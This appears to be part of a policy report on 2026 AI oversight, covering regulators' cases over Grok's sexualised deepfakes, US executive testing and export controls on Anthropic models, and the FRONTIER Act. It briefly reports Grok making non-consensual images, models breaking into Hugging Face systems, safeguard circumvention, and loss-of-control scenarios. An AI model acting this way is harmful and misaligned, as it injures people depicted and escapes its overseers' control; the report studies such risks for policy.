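| --- | --- | --- | --- |
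| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Did X assess and limit the risk of illegal images, and remove them quickly? | Case narrowed in October; no findings |
| ICO | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? | Formal investigations opened in February |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Undecided in early December |
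| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU GDPR | Did X have a lawful basis, protect data by design and assess the impact? | Inquiry opened in February |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Were X, xAI and their managers complicit in spreading illegal images, among other offences? | Investigating judges took over in May |
| California attorney general | State laws on sexual images and unfair competition | Did xAI make these images or help others make them? | Cease and desist letter in January; investigation continuing in February |
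| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | Consumer protection law, in Virginia's suit | Did the companies mislead users about safety? | Sued on 23 November |

Spain, Malaysia and the Netherlands also launched inquiries, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*. Virginia and Oregon named SpaceX as a defendant in their lawsuits because it now owns both X and xAI. In *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, Stanciuc (2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok.

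### Overlap without quick results

The companies had to explain much the same events again and again. The duplication is clearest between the ICO and the Irish authority, because the UK kept the EU's data protection law, with small changes, when it left the Union. Penalties can also add up. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and the ICO up to 4% of its turnover. A company with £1 billion a year could therefore face up to

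£100 million + £40 million = £140 million

in Britain alone, if all its revenue qualified.

The questions differ, though. Ofcom is asking how X dealt with illegal images on its network, the ICO is asking whether the companies could lawfully use someone's photograph in this way, and Virginia is asking whether they broke their promises to customers. The overlap also had a benefit of the kind Landau described, because the ICO's case covers xAI as well as X. The ICO can therefore examine how Grok's developer designed the chatbot, which Ofcom mostly can't. In *X marks the spot*, the law firm Macfarlanes says the ICO arguably has the more straightforward case.

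All this activity produced much less than expected. Ofcom used its formal powers to get information from X and planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. It found that some accounts could access pornography on X without an age check, and X fixed this. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the flaw wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the case. In October Ofcom set aside the part of the case on protecting children from harmful content so that it could finish the part on illegal content sooner.

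Meanwhile, Grok kept making the images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even after the user said the people pictured hadn't consented. Virginia's investigators got similar results shortly before they sued in November. When Grok refused one of their requests, its reply identified the words that had triggered the filter.

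Elon Musk, who controls the companies, didn't appear when Paris prosecutors summoned him for questioning in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The US Justice Department reportedly declined to cooperate with the prosecutors. In California, Bonta said in February that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers make some sexualised content (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

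A company can also narrow a case by choosing what it reports to regulators. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess their own risks every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it, and wants the Commission to say so clearly. Until it does, platforms have some room to choose the scope of their assessments.

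### The chatbots that online safety law missed

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can only talk to the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot generates.

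Suppose someone uses Grok to alter a photograph of a colleague.

| What the user does | What the Online Safety Act requires |
| --- | --- |
| Tags Grok on X, and the image appears as a post | X must manage the risk of illegal images and remove them |
| Makes a pornographic image in a private chat, with no web search | The provider must check users' ages |
| Makes a sexualised but non-pornographic image in the same chat | Nothing |
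| Saves that image and posts it on X | X has duties over the post, but the chatbot's provider has none over making the image |

Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, though it was considering a case about age checks. Since 6 February, it has been a crime for a user to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, and sharing one was already illegal. Data protection law also applies to the company. But the chatbot's provider had no duty, enforceable by an online safety regulator, to prevent the images.

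Ministers called this a loophole. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, thinks the word understates the problem, because Parliament wrote the duties for search services and services where users share content, and chatbots mainly do something else. A platform can take down a post, for instance, but not an image that a chatbot has already given to the one person who asked for it. The useful duty would be to test the chatbot and stop it from making the image.

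### How ministers proposed to close the gap

In February the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, DW reports. In March the government proposed changes to two bills, one on crime and one on children's wellbeing and schools (Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*). The House of Lords took a harsher approach, voting on 18 March to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government wanted to extend the Act instead.

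The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April (MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026)). It makes platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of being told that the person shown didn't consent, and bans the supply of "nudification" tools. The EU's ban on such tools took effect in December. For chatbots, the UK Act lets the technology secretary write regulations that bring illegal AI-generated content under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom gains no new authority from this power until a minister uses it.

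The power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* points out, and so could include an online photo editor that fills in a missing bit of sky. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, complained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that ministers were taking a very broad power without defining a chatbot. She also objected that the power dealt only with illegal content, though a chatbot can harm a child without breaking the law. A parent whose child is harmed in this way has nobody to turn to, because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police can't pursue a chatbot.

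Lawyers for businesses worry about the opposite problem. Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons thinks chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) says the government keeps changing the rules, often in a rush. Leaving the details to regulations lets ministers respond to new products faster than Parliament could, but a company can't tell from the Act itself whether it will be covered. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's undefined "threat" creates a similar uncertainty.

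### Would one AI regulator have done better?

The case for a single regulator begins with xAI's decisions as a developer. It advertised a "spicy mode" and, according to Virginia, had hardly anyone working on safety. Those decisions affected the app and the website as well as X. A regulator with power over AI products could have ordered xAI to fix the image generator once, without having to establish whether anyone had shared the results, and could have employed people able to test the fix. AISI has such people, and Kyle had named AI-generated child abuse images as one of its subjects, but it had no power to make xAI cooperate or change anything.

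However, the EU already had an AI Office in January 2026, and it didn't take the lead. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act and Ireland relied on data protection law, because the AI Act didn't yet ban such images. A British AI regulator would have had the same problem if its statute hadn't covered them. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't, because the images don't fit their definitions of catastrophic risk. A new agency would also have had to share the case, because Ofcom would still be responsible for posts on X, the ICO for personal data and the police for crimes.

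The law already applied to X, where most of the known images appeared. Ofcom and the Commission had the power to act but hadn't reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle doubts whether adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones, and for X that seems right. The separate app is different because it was under no duty that Ofcom could enforce. Extending the Online Safety Act would fix that more quickly than setting up a new agency, provided ministers write the regulations.

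A new regulator would be more useful for dangers that arise before a product reaches the public, when Ofcom has no posts to examine and the ICO may have no personal data at issue. The Commons committee designed its proposal mainly for those dangers. If Parliament adopts the proposal, it will still have to decide whether the new regulator, Ofcom or both should handle images like Grok's.

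## The US executive branch in 2026: testing and restricting models without a statute

Like Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no statute of its own. The President and the Commerce Secretary can therefore change its job without asking Congress, and the White House did so more than once in 2026. An executive order in June put national security agencies in charge of deciding which models the government should test. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

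### A testing unit that depends on agreements

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. The institute continued after President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected the unit to shift from safety to speeding up AI. It still kept testing models, and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

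CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration, and in May 2026 CAISI announced it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

Its leadership has been much less steady. In April the White House pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Commerce gave no public reason, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

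### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The administration changed its mind about testing after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May officials drafted an order that would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reports that, a few hours before the planned ceremony, Trump put off signing it. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

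The order's text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Three departments have 60 days to design it: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST.
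2. They develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
3. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

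The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer gave its partners a six-week head start, the government could first see the model

30 + 42 = 72 days

before the public did. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release, which makes it sound shorter than it may be.

Every step is voluntary for developers. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also gives nobody a right to sue if officials ignore it.

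The order never mentions CAISI. Commerce has a say in designing the process, but the order doesn't require the NSA director to consult it about which models are covered. The director must consult CISA, which may not have much capacity to help. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

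### What a cyber trigger leaves out

Like the EU's power to designate models, a trigger based on tested capability can cover a small model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer can't run a classified benchmark itself, so it has to ask the government whether it is in scope, and outsiders can't check the answer.

The trigger also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify on that basis alone. This matters more for specialised biological models than for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to be strong in both areas. Biden's order had set a lower compute threshold for specialised biological models, but Trump's leaves them out. Trump's order also doesn't tell anyone to test the biological capabilities of the general-purpose models.

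Loss of control is a harder case, because a model that escapes its developer may well do so by hacking. The benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system, but not whether it would do so without instructions. The order also ties government access to a planned release, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. Even if the framework had been ready by then, OpenAI could have followed it fully and still run that test without any official having seen the model.

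CAISI could have covered some of this. Its work had extended to biological weapons and other threats, and it already had agreements with the main developers. But CAISI was in trouble soon after Trump signed the order.

### The rivalry over testing

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies mostly on unnamed sources. They said some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

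A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that the entire administration was working closely together, and praised Cairncross. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role and get more resources. A developer would probably prefer an expert tester it already knows to a security agency that might slow down its releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could hold back innovation.

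The halt is better established than the motives behind it. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, publicly asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rather than to Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers, and points out that CAISI had published research on security weaknesses in Chinese models. This is a good argument because it is itself about national security, since American companies can't use unpublished assessments when choosing between Chinese and American models.

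By autumn the White House was taking over more of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays The Information's report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. Both officials spoke anonymously, and each gave an account that favored their own side.

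In November two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the unit more prominence and money. Both could happen, and without a statute that protects CAISI's independence or its budget, it depends on who is in the White House. (The unit has also changed its name again. In September Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

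### The export control order on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic introduced two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, a letter from Lutnick barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a licence for a particular export without first writing a general rule. The letter could cover foreigners inside the country because US export law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export to that person's home country, wherever the sharing happens. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying these controls to AI models and to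 providing access to them as an "unprecedented step".

Anthropic said it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality in real time (VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*), so it had to disable both models for everyone, though the letter hadn't ordered it to shut them down. The order about foreigners therefore cut off every American customer too, including any who were using the models to find and fix their own security flaws.

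Commerce restored access in stages, first allowing Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, which ended the restriction after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Licensing under a law made for exports

Requiring a company to get the government's permission before customers can use its product is licensing, whatever the law calls it. Trump's June order, issued ten days earlier, stated that it authorised no such licensing. The two documents don't strictly conflict, because the order's clause on licensing limits only its own section, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. Still, the order gave developers no warning that Commerce might impose such a requirement.

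Congress wrote export control law mainly to keep sensitive goods, software and know-how from reaching foreign rivals. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only its answer, not the model. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department advised that selling customers computing power over the internet wasn't an export of the kind it controls. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that Lutnick stretched the law to cover merely using a model, which raises the question of whether the government can decide who uses an AI system.

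The government replies that export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign militaries. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. If so, waiting for Congress would have been reckless, and few other laws would have let the government act the same day.

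That is a strong case for acting quickly, but a weaker one for acting in this way. If someone had found a way around the safeguards, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a Russian officer. The letter didn't restrict American criminals, and it protected the public from them only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the users it did restrict. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter also gave no specific details of the danger. That made it harder for the company to fix the problem or argue that there wasn't one.

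A court might have objected to the order, since the Supreme Court has been skeptical of agencies that claim large new powers under old statutes. But the 2018 export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency, and the order was in force so briefly that a ruling is unlikely. Commerce could therefore issue a similar order without knowing whether the first was legal.

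In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process" that is transparent and based on technical facts.

### The framework nobody has published

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August and met with companies to discuss it, but hasn't published the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that nobody outside the process could tell what standards the government wanted companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

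There are good reasons for some secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep those capabilities private. A published test could also help an attacker, or let a developer train its model to get the right score. But the column admits that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy makes it hard to trust the government's judgement.

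These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but not the scope of the framework, from which an attacker would learn very little. According to Politico, the reviews would focus on top-tier American products and exempt cheaper AI software. If that is right, the real framework is narrower than the published order, which covers any model with the necessary cyber skills. A cheap model that was good at hacking would then meet the order's definition but not be reviewed, and the public would have no way to know.

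Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A large company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, while a small one has to guess what it says or spend time finding out whom to ask.

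Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters to testers such as Britain's institute, which had already lost access to American models once. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* also says participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and closer attention from security officials. What happened to Fable 5 gives developers another reason not to refuse. There isn't much evidence yet of how strong this pressure is, partly because companies that decline a review don't have to disclose it.

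### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers at each company: internal controls on its frontier models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

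The accord covers more kinds of harm than the June order. It includes biological and chemical threats, and it calls for companies to make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, as had happened at Hugging Face. But it gives officials no power over any of these harms. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The companies will write the standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no government auditor and no common method of testing.

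*Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that the companies already did most of this, and that the accord asks for less than several of them had publicly demanded that month. It also suggests that they want their own practices to become law, since the accord says it may make sense to codify these steps over time. The first complaint is fair. The claim about motives is speculation, though setting up the same four layers would certainly be expensive for smaller developers.

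In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief, and it is due to report within 120 days on the risks and the role the government should play (Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*). The force joined many government bodies already working on AI, but it reports directly to the President and might be able to settle disputes between the others.

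The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

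### Harm from overlap and harm from secrecy

By December the executive branch had four ways of dealing with frontier models, each with a different basis and scope.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Main concern | Can officials stop a release? | What the public can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's agreements | Developers' consent | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats | No | No new assessments since June |
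| Order 14409 and its framework | Executive order | Advanced cyber capabilities | No | The order, but not the framework |
| Export control letter | Export control law | Use by foreign nationals | Yes, in effect | Mostly what Anthropic and the press disclosed |
| September accord | None | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems | No | The text, and deadlines for the companies |

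Overlap mostly harmed the government itself. If the unnamed officials are right, the order made a new group repeat CAISI's work, and disputes over who was in charge took up time that a small unit could have spent on testing. Developers also had to guess which office's approval mattered. Freeman and Rossi would expect these problems when agencies share a subject without coordinating, and a clear agreement between Commerce and the security agencies could remove many of them without abolishing either tester. The NSA knows much more about hacking, while CAISI has worked on other dangers and, until June, could tell the public what it found.

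Secrecy hurts people outside the government, and would even if a single agency ran everything. The Fable 5 order came from one department, and the main complaints were that it gave no details and that the government hadn't published it (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Researchers can't find mistakes in a secret assessment. State officials who receive developers' risk summaries under the new frontier laws can't compare them with federal test results, and Congress can't easily judge the quality of the reviews.

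A dispute between offices seems to have helped cause the instruction to stop publishing, so the instruction involved both problems, but they need different remedies. Moving CAISI's leaders into the White House may reduce the rivalry, but it won't bring the assessments back. Without a new law, the White House could publish the framework's scope and procedure and a list of the models reviewed, even while the agencies were still arguing over who should test them. A later president could stop publishing just as easily. Several bills would write federal oversight of frontier models into law, though lawmakers hadn't agreed on the core ideas by early December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

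## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: limits written into a bill

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills that would write federal oversight of frontier models into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to carry out most of the oversight, and it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. The bill also limits most of the powers it gives these officials. Those limits would make mission creep difficult, but some would also stop the new office from keeping up with the technology.

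### How a 269-page draft became a narrow bill

The two sponsors began in June with a much broader text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its four titles covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and it included sections on AI lessons in schools, impersonation of federal officials and liquid cooling. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill.

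So the sponsors split up the package. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the pieces could be recombined in time for a vote in December.

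Splitting the draft kept schools and jobs out of the new regulator's remit, but it also separated the regulator from the testers. The June draft would have written CAISI into law, moved it out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. A companion bill, H.R. 9363, would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation under a different Commerce official, the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). Passing only the FRONTIER Act would leave the regulator without a testing unit of its own, while passing only the companion bill would still leave the testers without a regulator to act on their findings.

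### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as in California's SB 53. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on how much money the developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

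| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added at this tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
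| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | $8 billion | $25 billion | Very large |
| Birch | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large |
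| Cedar | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer only |

Cedar spends ten times as much as Birch but has fewer duties, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. Cedar wouldn't need a safety framework, an auditor or a registration. If it used its model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish a report on the model either, and the government might hear from it only after a serious incident. California's revenue test has a similar gap, though a frontier law probably ought to cover a company like Cedar well.

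The June draft was worse on this point. It used only revenue, so Cedar would have owed nothing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the higher tiers in the July version as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which makes the revenue test sound less important than it is. Deleting that test would put Cedar in the top tier. It's hard to see whom the test protects, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

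The spending test is fairly well drafted. It counts spending however a company's accountants record it, and the company has to check its totals on the first day of every month. Cedar would therefore move up to the large tier soon after its sales passed $50 million, and would then have at least 90 days to publish a framework. The test also eases the accounting problem for a company like Google, which wouldn't need to separate general-purpose research from the AI in its advertising business because the bill counts all AI spending.

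### A closed list of harms

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Both set minimums of 50 people or $1 billion from a single incident, and both list the same routes to harm: weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, and escape from control. The bill adds cyber weapons to California's list of weapons. It excludes publicly available information, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss. The June draft excluded only federal activity and didn't require a single incident. The definition therefore became narrower over the summer, even though cyber weapons were added.

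The Under Secretary couldn't widen this definition, because the bill specifies which rules the office may write and none of them can add a category of harm. An office set up to prevent disasters therefore couldn't use regulations to expand into deepfakes or hiring software, as California's privacy agency was accused of using them to expand into AI. But the definition also excludes some very serious harms. A model that secretly manipulated millions of voters wouldn't meet it if nobody was hurt and no property was lost.

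The bill's incident reporting is broader. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured, whereas California requires death or bodily injury. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report July's break-in within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer might argue that it never lost control of agents it could have shut down at any time. The bill tells the Under Secretary to define a "substantial modification" of a model, which is the kind of explicit instruction that agencies need after *Loper Bright*. A similar instruction to define loss of control would be sensible.

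The standard for the largest developers is looser than the list of harms suggests. Their verification organisations must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million.

A model expected to produce $20 billion in benefits passes easily on this arithmetic, though many people would object to a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster on that scale. The bill doesn't specify how to compare deaths with profits, or whether benefits to the developer count as much as benefits to everyone else. The Under Secretary could address some of this in the minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill itself requires comparing benefits with risks.

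### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there isn't time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
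3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order, but only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for

45 + 90 = 135 days

before the Secretary had to make a second finding. Except on constitutional grounds, it couldn't go to court until there was a final order. That is a long time without a judge, but it's much better than what Anthropic got with the Fable 5 order. The Secretary would have to give reasons, state what would end the restriction and notify Congress within three days.

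The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is meant to stop the executive branch from using another law to avoid the safeguards, but whether it applies depends on the government's reason for acting. The reason given in the Fable 5 letter was the risk that foreign military intelligence officers would exploit the models. The government could therefore argue that a similar letter had nothing to do with imminent catastrophe, though a judge might not believe it.

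"Imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. A model that could help someone build a weapon in five years arguably poses a present risk. On that reading, the Secretary could act against almost any model with dangerous capabilities. A court would more likely give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close in time. Congress could remove the doubt by saying whether the risk or the harm must be near.

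Supporters of the bill have the opposite worry. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verification organisations, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill does little to allow this. If a verification organisation recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about them. The bill sets no direct penalty for replying that it will do nothing, though the Under Secretary may write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. Only the verification organisations must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and they assess only very large developers, so nobody would have that duty for Birch or Cedar.

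### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but never lower them. It requires a review at least every two years, and no increase could take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

This prevents the expansion that worries small developers. An official couldn't extend regulation to university laboratories or start-ups by lowering the compute threshold to 10^24, because only Congress could lower it. Letting officials only raise the dollar thresholds also makes some sense, because inflation and growth tend to make fixed dollar amounts too low, a complaint banks have made about their own thresholds.

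Compute is different because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

in two years. A new model with that capability would be well below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about it.

Tripling is close to what researchers have measured. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

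| Time for the compute requirement to halve | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today |
| --- | --- |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 |

That study measured how well models predict text, using data that ended in 2023, so the rate for a dangerous skill today could be quite different. But the rate would have to be almost zero for the threshold to cover the model. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the model needs less than a third of the compute that would bring it into scope.

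The company tiers don't solve this. A very large developer's safety framework has to cover its frontier models, but a small, very capable model from the same company isn't a frontier model under the bill. The emergency power has the same limit. If the Secretary had already suspended a larger model, the order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, but it wouldn't cover a small model built independently.

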